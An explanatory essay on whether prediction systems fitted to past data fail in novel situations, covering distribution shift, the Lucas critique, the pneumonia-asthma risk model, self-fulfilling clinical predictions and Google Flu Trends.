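# Decision support from past experience without a causal model: whether it fails in novel situations, and how to tell

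## What it means to advise from past cases without a model of causes

A decision-support system is software whose output informs a person's decision, such as a risk score for a patient, a weather forecast or a recommendation about parole. Many of these systems are experience-based, meaning that their makers fitted them to records of past cases and wrote no causal model into them. A causal model describes which variables influence which, precisely enough to predict the result of an intervention on one of them. An intervention changes a variable from outside, as a treatment or a policy does, while observation is only seeing what value the variable happens to take.

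Observational data can be enough for prediction, but advice usually concerns an intervention. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* (Cox, 2021) illustrates the difference with a dataset in which fathers' heights account for about 7.5% of the variation in their grown children's heights, so knowing a father's height helps a little in predicting his child's. Suppose that tall men tend to marry tall women and that only the mother's height affects the child's. The fitted line would be the same as if the father's height had an effect, and it would predict equally well, but making fathers taller would not make their children taller.

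Cox also says that current AI is usually most fragile in novel situations, because it lacks common sense and cannot reason about causes where past data offer no stable pattern. Cox takes this suspicion about experience-based systems as a premise and gives it as the reason for wanting causal systems. Whether it is true depends on what "novel" means and on what the system faces.

### The actuary's table and the broken leg

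In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with rules that count past outcomes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence. The earliest study Meehl found came from the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner on 21 factors, adding one point for each favourable one. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. In 2000, Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons of clinicians with mechanical rules. The rule was ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in under 6%.

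Burgess's points system contained no theory of crime. Recht attributes the success of such rules to the way people score forecasts. They compare averages, and among people with identical records, the best average comes from stating the rate at which such people had the outcome. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. In a group where 30% reoffend, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.21, the lowest possible, while stating 50% gives 0.25. The Brier score is a proper score, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. A table of past rates is therefore close to the best possible forecast, provided that the rates still hold. Recht says that when new cases are completely unlike the old ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary can forecast well.

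Meehl himself described an exception, in which a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who notices the leg will cut the forecast to nearly zero. The clinician is applying a small causal model, in which a broken leg keeps people at home whatever they did on earlier Fridays. Meehl granted that experts can catch such cases, but he also wanted someone to check how often their overrides were right, since an expert who makes too many exceptions may do worse than the table.

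If one Friday in a hundred involves a broken leg, a table that ignores broken legs loses only about one percentage point of accuracy. But a table can be accurate on average and still fail completely in a rare situation, and its average accuracy doesn't help the person who has to decide in that situation.

### A relation that policy changes

The table lacks a fact about Glotz's leg. A harder problem arises when acting on the table changes the rates in it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas raised this objection to the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Those models contained a Phillips curve, a relation fitted to past data in which higher inflation goes with higher output and lower unemployment. Some economists took the curve to mean that a country could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

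Lucas asks the reader to imagine sellers who see the price in their own market and cannot tell at once whether demand for their product has risen or all prices have. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. Leaving the long-run trend aside, this gives

output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where k is a positive number and expected inflation is the average rate that past policy has produced. Put in some illustrative figures. With k at 0.5 and average inflation at 2%, a year of 4% inflation brings output 1% above trend, and a statistician who fits the past years will find a dependable trade-off. Then the government makes 4% its permanent policy. Sellers come to expect 4%, the bracket goes to zero and the additional output disappears. The fitted relation described the past accurately and was worthless for this decision. Even k is not fixed, because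 in Lucas's model it shrinks when policy makes the general price level more volatile.

He concluded that policy comparisons made with these models are "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". He deduced this from the premise that people come to know what a policy is and respond sensibly to it. As evidence, he noted that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the beginning of the inflation then under way but missed the shift in the curve that followed. He thought the models made good short-run forecasts and would improve. He credited the idea behind his critique largely to earlier economists, including Frank Knight and John Muth. For comparing policies, he proposed a causal model of how people's behaviour depends on the policy rule. He saw some hope for this approach where a government announces its rules and the public understands them, but none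 for arbitrary, unannounced measures.

### Four ways for conditions to change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was fitted to and the data it receives in use. An environment is a setting that data come from, such as a hospital, a region or a period. Moving to a new environment can bring a new mix of familiar cases, inputs outside the past range, a changed relation between inputs and outcome, or changes caused by acting on the system's advice. These shifts need different fixes.

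In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person has a job. They included too many people aged 25 or under, whose status is easy to predict because most are still in school, so that the general population would be a new mix of familiar cases. The model was right for 69% of the general population. Because the training data included some older people, the researchers could give those records more weight, which raised accuracy to 80%.

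When the training data included nobody over 25, most older people in the general population fell outside the range of past inputs. Accuracy was 66%, and reweighting could not help because the data contained no older people. Fitting a new model to people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a starker example, in which a classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs must sort cartoons of them. Record-breaking weather poses the same difficulty for forecasting systems fitted to past weather. Statisticians use "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcome unchanged, so the term covers both the overrepresentation of young people in the training data and the switch from photographs to cartoons.

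In "concept shift", the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and applied it in Maryland, where it was right 61% of the time. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs. Marylanders have more education on average, and it affects employment, so two people with the same recorded details had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Such a shift can occur even if education affects employment in the same way in both states. It depends on which inputs the model has, and a different list might have shown no change.

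If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, adding more data from before the change does not fix a model's predictions and may make them worse. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) derives the error of a fitted model mathematically in a simplified setting and finds that, depending on how strong the change is, error in the new environment can rise steadily as the training set grows.

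Some changes come from acting on the advice itself. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out that using a risk model may invalidate its predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of death. Doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, and 20% die. The model now appears to have overestimated the risk, although it was right about untreated patients, whom nobody observes any more. If its makers refit it to the new records, it will give the group a 20% risk. A doctor who takes this to be the risk without treatment, and so withholds the treatment, will put the patients back at 40%. Similarly, a pneumonia risk model treated asthma as protective because the effect of treatment was hidden in the records. The Phillips curve fails in the same way, but through changes in sellers' expectations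 instead of treatment.

### Worse than before, or worse than the alternative

The claim that experience-based systems fail in novel situations because they lack a causal model conflates whether a system does worse than it did in familiar situations with whether it does worse than an available alternative that has a causal model. A system may lose ten points of accuracy and still beat every available causal model, either because the causal models lose as much or because they were never as good. A causal model counts as available only if someone knows how to build it.

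Even the comparison with the system's own past is easy to get wrong. Medical researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They measure it by external validation, a test on data from an environment that supplied no training data. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) show with simulated patients that the AUROC can make a system look better or worse than it is.

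The simulated patients had a single risk factor. In one simulation, the factor had the same effect in the new population, but the patients varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 even though the model was still correct, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank. In another simulation, the factor had a weaker effect in the new population, with a coefficient of 2 instead of 3, so the model was wrong about the new patients. AUROC stayed at 0.92 because these patients also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which offset the weaker effect (2 × 1.5 = 3 × 1).

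A benchmark can distinguish the two situations. It is calculated by simulating an outcome for each new patient, with the model's predicted risk as the probability, and computing the AUROC. The average over many repetitions is the AUROC to expect if the model's predicted risks are correct for these patients. Where the patients were merely more alike, the benchmark was about 0.88, so the fall in AUROC needed no further explanation. Where the effect had weakened, the benchmark was 0.96, well above the model's actual AUROC of 0.92.

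In practice, drops in performance tend to have more than one cause. Van Calster and colleagues report on 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the data used to develop them to 0.64 at external validation. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external figure to 0.68, so roughly a third of the drop came from testing on a more uniform group. The rest may have several causes, including overfitting and differences in measurement.

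AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Over the same years, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so by the end its average prediction was nearly three times the actual death rate.

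Where researchers have outcomes from the new environment, they can go further and divide up the loss. Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old records from new ones, and treat the cases that it cannot place with confidence as shared between the environments. They then split the rise in error into three differences:

- for the new mix of familiar cases, the error on shared cases minus the error on all old cases, both under the old relation;
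- for the changed relation, the error on shared cases under the new relation minus the error on the same cases under the old one;
- for inputs outside the past range, the error on all new cases minus the error on shared cases, both under the new relation.

The intermediate figures cancel when added together, leaving the total. The researchers concede that the border between the familiar-mix share and the out-of-range share is somewhat arbitrary. A large share for the changed relation does not identify which input caused the system to fail, or whether any single input did.

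### A cause and a marker

The suspected cause of failure in new situations is usually an unstable correlation, one that holds in the training data but weakens or reverses elsewhere. Much of the literature calls such a correlation "spurious", which is slightly misleading because it may be real where the data came from. When a system uses such a correlation instead of the feature its makers intended, it has taken a shortcut.

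An example with invented numbers shows why shortcuts are hard to avoid. The outcome is yes in half the cases and no in the other half. A cause of the outcome agrees with it in 80% of cases in every environment. A marker, such as the type of scanner that a hospital keeps for its emergency patients, has no influence on the outcome but agrees with it in 90% of the training cases. The marker's errors are unrelated to the cause's errors.

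The best rule on the training data is to give the marker's answer every time, which scores 90%. Knowing the cause as well doesn't improve a yes-or-no answer, because the marker is right more often when the two disagree. The marker is right and the cause wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases, while the cause is right and the marker wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. In a new environment where the marker agrees with the outcome in a share q of cases, the rule scores q, and the cause alone still scores 80%.

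| Marker agrees in | Marker rule scores | Cause alone scores | Worse than in training? | Worse than the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | no | no |
| 85% | 85% | 80% | yes | no |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | yes | level |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | yes | yes |
| 30% | 30% | 80% | yes | yes |

Between 90% and 80%, the rule has deteriorated, but switching to the cause would still reduce accuracy. Below 80%, the cause is more accurate, and the margin can become very large. The example also favors the causal side by assuming that somebody has identified the cause, measured it, and found it equally reliable everywhere. The Maryland model's inputs did not meet these conditions.

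Averages complicate the choice further. Suppose the marker rule is right in 90% of cases in nine environments out of ten, and in 30% of cases in the tenth. Its average is then 84%, four points higher than that of the rule based on the cause. The marker rule is therefore the one to use by Meehl's scoring, but it is the wrong rule for someone who works in the tenth environment.

Developers normally test a system on cases set aside at random from the same data. The marker agrees with the outcome in about 90% of these held-out cases too, because they come from the same place. The marker rule therefore scores ten points higher than the cause, and a bigger test only makes that gap more certain. Looking only at the held-out cases where cause and marker disagree doesn't help, because the marker is right in 18 of them for every 8 where the cause is right. A random split preserves every correlation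 in the data, stable or not, so the score can't show which ones are stable.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip-fracture classifier that closely resembles the invented case. Its developers trained it on X-ray images from several sites, and it had an AUROC of 0.78 on a randomly held-out test set of 5,970 images. When they matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital factors such as scanner model and order priority, it fell to 0.52, barely above chance. Some fall was to be expected, as with the simulated patients, because matching makes the remaining patients more alike. But the drop almost to chance after matching on hospital factors suggests that much of the original score came from those factors, which are not features of the hip itself.

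Sometimes a held-out test cannot rank the candidates. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models that perform about equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. In the invented example, the two rules tie if the marker agrees in 80% of the training cases, and chance details of the fitting then decide which one the developers get. The paper adds that a high score on unfamiliar data is no guarantee either, because it can be accidental. For example, the marker rule would score 90% again in an external validation at a hospital with the same scanner routine.

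It is much easier to find out whether a system relies on a marker than whether the marker is unstable. To test reliance, one only needs to change the marker in the input, hold the cause fixed and see whether the answer changes. To detect instability, one needs either data from an environment where the marker behaves differently or some knowledge of how the marker comes to track the outcome. In at least one situation, the knowledge is enough without the data. If someone sets the marker to "yes" for every patient, it will match the outcome half the time, so the rule will score 50%. A person who knows that the marker has no influence on the outcome can work this out without collecting new cases.

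## A pneumonia risk model that treated asthma as protective

Researchers also needed to know how a pattern had arisen to see what was wrong with a pneumonia model in the 1990s. The Cost-Effective Health Care project in Pittsburgh wanted to find out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died in hospital. The models could use 46 facts about each patient from admission, such as age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

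The researchers compared the models by how many patients died among those each model rated safest, and did not report AUROC. When each model selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died, regardless of the model. For shares between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. A new study would have needed about 450,000 patients on average to establish that a given model differed from logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs.

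Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) later reported AUROC figures for the same patients and the same data split in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Logistic regression scored 0.843 and the best of their newer models scored 0.858. They recall that the 1990s neural network, the most accurate model of its time, beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients and scored 0.86 to logistic regression's 0.77 on another pneumonia dataset. The project still rejected the neural network as too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

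The reason was an if-then rule, produced by one of the eight methods, that gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average patient.

The 1997 comparison does not mention this rule, so we know of its discovery from the recollection of Caruana, who worked on both studies. The pattern is better documented, since the 2015 team found it again in the same records with a new model. The explanation is medically plausible but has less support, because the 2015 paper gives no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how those who didn't go fared.

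### Accurate under existing care

The rule could be both accurate and dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they get intensive care, that 20% would die at home, and that 11% of other patients die in hospital. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk would be accurate, even when tested on held-out patients, because they had the same care. But a doctor deciding whom to send home needs the 20% figure, which can't be found in the records because every patient in them was in hospital.

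The model estimates

P(death | the patient's details), under the care that hospitals chose,

while the decision depends on

P(death | the patient's details, if the doctor sends the patient home).

The project's researchers knew about this gap. Cooper and colleagues state that they must assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the rule-learning method, states the same assumption and lists it as a limitation. The assumption is reasonable for a young patient with a mild infection, but it fails for asthmatics if their low risk results from the care they would lose by going home.

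No method, causal or otherwise, could have worked out the effect of intensive care from these inputs, because the 46 facts about each patient did not include treatment. Two of the eight methods in the 1997 comparison were causal discovery algorithms, which search data for a network of dependencies between variables, but the researchers used them only to predict deaths. These algorithms did about as well as the other methods. A causal model for this decision would have needed either records of patients treated at home or a doctor's knowledge of what happens to untreated asthmatics. The team planned to use a second database that covered both home and hospital patients, and to predict outcomes separately for each setting.

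Even without the asthma problem, the most accurate model would have been the wrong one to use. Ambrosino and colleagues built a series of rule sets with increasing penalties for calling a patient low-risk who then died. The most accurate set classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but it called nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 people who died. The project's clinicians wanted no more than 1% of the low-risk group to die. One rule set that met this target called 35% of patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 people died. Its overall accuracy was only 45% because it classed most survivors as high-risk.

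### What clinicians can find by reading a model

The researchers noticed the asthma rule because they could read it. Nobody could read the neural network, but they assumed it had learned the same pattern from the same records. Caruana and colleagues say they could have fixed this fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the network because it might contain other faults they didn't know about. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, in which case following the network would have meant sending them home too. Logistic regression had also given asthma a protective weight, but a researcher could see that weight and change it.

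The 2015 paper presents a more accurate kind of readable model. Its prediction is a sum:

log-odds of death = baseline + one effect for each input + one effect for each of a few pairs of inputs,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The pneumonia model has 46 single effects and 10 for pairs. Each single effect is a curve that a doctor can look at. A fever above 41.5°C, for example, adds a point or more to the sum, and one point takes an average patient from a risk of about 10% to about 23%. The asthma effect is negative. To repair the model, an expert can delete that effect or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it is easy, but to redraw it the expert has to supply a number that the hospital records don't contain.

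The curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the team suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognised either problem. Predicted risk was also lower for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

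The method depends on a reviewer who knows enough to notice when an effect is implausible. Any doctor will question a protective effect of asthma, but other curves are harder to judge. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and a change of insurance. They suggest that the second may come from doctors treating the very old differently or may be an accident of the fitting, but they can't tell which. A reviewer may also remove a surprising effect that is real.

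Correlated inputs make it less reliable to read the model's curves. The team acknowledges that the curves for some inputs would change if others were added or removed and the model refitted. Suppose that most asthmatics in the records also have wheezing and chronic lung disease. Fitting may then spread the benefit of intensive care over all three inputs, as three dips too small to notice. If asthma is deleted from the data and the model refitted, the other two inputs can take over much of its effect, and the model will still underestimate the risk of sending these patients home.

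Review also gets harder as models grow. The same paper describes a hospital readmission model with 3,956 inputs. Instead of trying to examine the whole model, the researchers showed the six largest effects for each of three patients. Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that an AUROC of 0.95 on test data is not enough for safe use in healthcare, and that a human expert must first be able to understand and edit the model. The pneumonia case supports this as a minimum requirement, but two suspicious effects went unrecognised for about twenty years in a dataset with only 46 inputs.

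### When harm improves the score

With the invented asthma figures, hospitals could catch the error by checking the model's accuracy after they begin to use it, but only after patients had died. Of the asthmatics sent home, 20% would die although the model had ranked them among the safest, so its AUROC would fall.

In other cases, a harmful model's AUROC goes up. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to use less radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the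 hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 65 and 25 do. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model correctly predicts survival rates of 70% and 50%. When the hospital stops treating the fast group, 25 more of those patients die within six months, and survivors in that group fall from 50 to 25. Because the gap between the groups is now wider, the model is more likely to rank a survivor above a non-survivor. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.73 despite the extra deaths.

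| What the hospital did before | What it does with the model | Survivors among 200 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everyone | Only for slow-growing tumours | 120 → 95 | 0.60 → 0.73 |
| Radiotherapy for no one | Only for slow-growing tumours | 90 → 95 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| No preventive drug for anyone | Drug for high-risk patients | 150 → 170 | 0.70 → 0.60 |

The first two rows end with the same patients treated and the same AUROC, but the model did harm in one and good in the other, only because the earlier practice differed. The third row is a separate invented case, in which 100 people have a 40% risk of death that a drug halves, and another 100 have a 10% risk. Here the AUROC falls because the drug works. A hospital that dropped the model because of its declining AUROC would give up a policy that saved 20 lives.

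Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simplified setting with two groups of patients whose proportions stay the same. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors give it to the one with the better outlook, the AUROC cannot fall after deployment. The model is harmful if this policy takes the treatment away from a group that benefited from it. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so good external validation doesn't rule out harm. In simulations where the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, the researchers also found harmful models whose AUROC rose, in some runs by more than 0.1.

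Checking calibration would reveal the problem with the radiotherapy model, which predicts 50% survival for a group in which 25% now survive. But a model also loses calibration when a treatment succeeds, as with the preventive drug. The paper proves that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated in use only if, for each group, the treatment stays the same or the change in treatment doesn't affect the outcome. It concludes that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

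That conclusion is too strong for the pneumonia project, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. The project's goal was to send patients home without affecting their survival. A model that achieved this would stay calibrated for deaths and still save money and spare people a hospital stay.

These results are about possible models, and the paper contains no patient data. It cites scores for small cell lung cancer as a real practice with the same structure. The scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment, and the paper doesn't show that they have harmed anyone. Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative prediction". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this field, reports that medical studies have observed self-fulfilling prophecies in decisions about resuscitation, with effects on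 survival. If doctors expect a patient to die and therefore don't resuscitate, the death will appear in the records as a correct prediction. A model refitted to those records will then make the same prediction with more confidence.

### Testing the advice

A model's accuracy can rise or fall when patients do worse, so an evaluation has to compare patients' outcomes with and without its advice. Cooper and colleagues proposed such a trial in 1997. They suggested choosing at random which clinicians could consult the model, rather than assigning patients at random to home or hospital, which would have left some very ill people at home. The model would be a success if these clinicians' patients had no higher rates of death and serious illness than other clinicians' patients, and if more of them stayed at home.

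Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same design, which they call a cluster randomised trial because all of a clinician's patients are in the same arm. This prevents a doctor from applying what she learned from the model to patients who are supposed to be treated without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also criticise US and European drug regulators for focusing their monitoring guidance on predictive performance.

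Comparing outcomes before and after a system's introduction is easier but less reliable, because other things change too. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced a risk score for deciding whether to jail defendants before trial. They warn that the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of wider criminal justice reforms.

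Trials of decision aids have had mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, including the advisers, so the predictions' share of the gain is unknown. In another experiment, officials chose at random which caseworkers could use a tool that recommended employment programmes to jobseekers. The tool estimated the effect of each programme on each person, as a causal approach requires, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. Estimating the right quantity helps little if nobody acts on the estimates, and only a test with real users can show whether people will.

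A trial can also miss the danger a model poses to asthmatics if they are a small share of the patients, because the average outcome may still improve. The researchers therefore need to decide in advance which groups to examine separately, and reading the model beforehand can help them choose.

### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions need neither a causal model nor a trial. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning* that high-stakes systems should rest on explicit causal assumptions, but accept that a prediction may be enough when the decision doesn't affect the predicted outcome. For example, taking an umbrella because of a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. Similarly, a hospital could safely use the pneumonia model to estimate how many of its inpatients will die next winter, as long as it keeps treating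 them as before.

Kern and colleagues' own example is hospital discharge, where they say that keeping or releasing a patient typically doesn't influence the course of the disease. But in the asthma case, the place of treatment probably made a large difference to pneumonia patients with asthma, though it made little difference to the mildly ill. A prediction can therefore be enough to make the same decision for some patients but not others, and establishing that it is enough requires causal knowledge.

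A prediction can also guide a treatment that does change the outcome, if doctors already know how the benefit depends on the risk. For example, people at high risk of heart disease can expect to gain more from cholesterol-lowering drugs. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, it lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by one, so ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit. Trials of the drug provide the causal knowledge, and the model only has to predict the risk. But it must predict the risk without the drug, which records of people already taking it will understate.

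## Google's flu estimates and the simple forecast that beat them

An estimate of how much flu is going around this week can't change how many people already have it, so here too a system fitted to past data might be enough. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. It publishes this share as the official figure, one to two weeks late. In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's Google searches to estimate this share within about a day.

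Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built the system. They took the 50 million most common US search queries and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches in each of nine regions. They then tried every query on its own in the formula

log-odds of a flu-like visit = a + b × log-odds of the search,

where a and b are numbers fitted to the CDC's past figures. This took 450 million fitted models. They ranked the queries by how closely the resulting estimates followed the CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fitting, and added up the searches for the best ones. The top 45 together gave the best fit.

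The ranking used no medical knowledge. All 45 queries concerned flu, its complications, or related illnesses and remedies, which the team took as a sign that the method worked. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including the 81st, "oscar nominations". Searches about high school basketball ranked well because the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

The team tested the finished model on 42 previously unused weeks from March 2007 to May 2008. The average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Testing on a later period is stricter than testing on weeks chosen at random, but these weeks included an ordinary winter flu season like those in the training data. The CDC had published no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so nobody had fitted or checked the model on a summer week. Ginsberg and colleagues also warned that in a pandemic, worried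 healthy people might search more and push the estimates too high.

### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

The first pandemic came within months, when a new strain, H1N1 or swine flu, reached the United States in spring 2009. Google's estimates were too low. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that flu-like illness peaked that spring at 2.7% of visits nationally, while Google's estimate was 1.5%. Added up over the spring wave, the rise in Google's estimates above their normal level for the time of year was 3% of the corresponding rise in flu-like illness. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

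Cook, Conrad and colleagues, from Google and the CDC, examined the same failure in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011). They found a correlation of only 0.29 in the first wave, even after excluding the two weeks with the most news coverage. For March to December 2009 as a whole, the correlation was 0.91, the same as before the pandemic, although the typical error had tripled from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together, so forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, as Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022).

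In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries and included the spring wave in its training data. The new model did much better that autumn, estimating a peak of 7.1% when the actual peak was 7.7%. But from August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13, the official figure peaked at 6.1%, and Google's estimate peaked at 10.6% three weeks later, though the correlation between Google's estimates and the official figures remained high that winter too. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), the best-known analysis of the episode, begins with a February 2013 news report that Google was predicting more than double the CDC's figure.

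### Why searches stopped matching illness

*The Parable of Google Flu* calls the original system "part flu detector, part winter detector". A search through 50 million queries for matches to 1,152 weekly figures will find some that match by chance or because they peak in the same season as flu. According to the paper, the developers removed such queries ad hoc, but according to Ginsberg and colleagues, the basketball searches were excluded because they ranked below the cut-off.

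None of the 45 queries looked out of place, so reading the list would not have revealed a problem as obvious as the asthma rule. But nearly half of the search volume in the original model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia and their symptoms. Cook and colleagues found that people searched for these less than expected during the pandemic, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the official figures. Bronchitis searches were probably a marker in the sense used earlier, rising with flu in ordinary winters but not necessarily in a spring epidemic of a different strain. The official figures may also have meant something different in the first wave, because people with mild symptoms were more willing to see a doctor.

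The usual explanation for the 2012–13 overestimates, which Google's engineers shared, was that alarming news coverage had set off searches about flu symptoms. These searches made up about 69% of the 2009 model's search volume, up from 8% in the previous model. They seem more closely related to the illness, but healthy people who have just read about flu may make them too. Winter queries do not explain the overestimates, because the 2009 model gave complications much less weight.

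*The Parable of Google Flu* objects that one season's panic cannot explain two years of high estimates, and that the 2009 model had performed well during earlier panics over bird flu and swine flu. The first objection is strong, but the second is weaker because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data that included both earlier panics, which partly explains why it performed well during them.

The paper puts more weight on changes to the search engine. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, which could lead someone looking up flu to search for flu treatments. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as fever now returned possible diagnoses. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its list of queries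 and outsiders had to reconstruct likely ones with another Google tool.

If this explanation is right, the developers would have needed a causal model of why people search, including the effect of Google's own changes to its search engine, to prevent the overestimates. A causal model of how flu spreads would not have prevented them.

### Comparison with recent official counts

Flu levels change slowly, so even an old official count is a good guide to the current level, and a correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds. Goel and colleagues found in 2010 that Google's estimates were not much better than a simple projection from CDC data two weeks old. *The Parable of Google Flu* repeated the comparison for later years, using a model based only on past official counts and the time of year. That model had about a third less error than Google's, and even counts three weeks old gave better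 estimates than Google's.

The same analysis found that if Google's estimate was too high one week, it would probably be too high the next, and that the size and direction of the errors varied with the season. Such patterns are a warning sign because someone could have used them to correct the estimates. Suppose an estimate was two points too high last week and 80% of an error usually carries over to the following week. Subtracting 1.6 points from this week's estimate would then improve it. Checking for these patterns requires only a record of past estimates and outcomes, not a rival forecast or a theory of what went wrong. But it can't identify the cause of the errors.

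Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that predicts this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. The rule has no parameters to fit and uses only one number. From March 2007 to August 2015, the full period for which Google's estimates exist, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google's estimates by 0.38.

These comparisons gave the simple forecasts an unfair advantage because the researchers used the CDC's final figures, which forecasters didn't have at the time. The CDC revises its figures for weeks, sometimes months, after their first release as more doctors' reports arrive. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) used an archive of first releases instead. The last-week rule still won, but by less.

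| Analysis | Error measure | Google | Recent counts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Parable of Google Flu* | average miss | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
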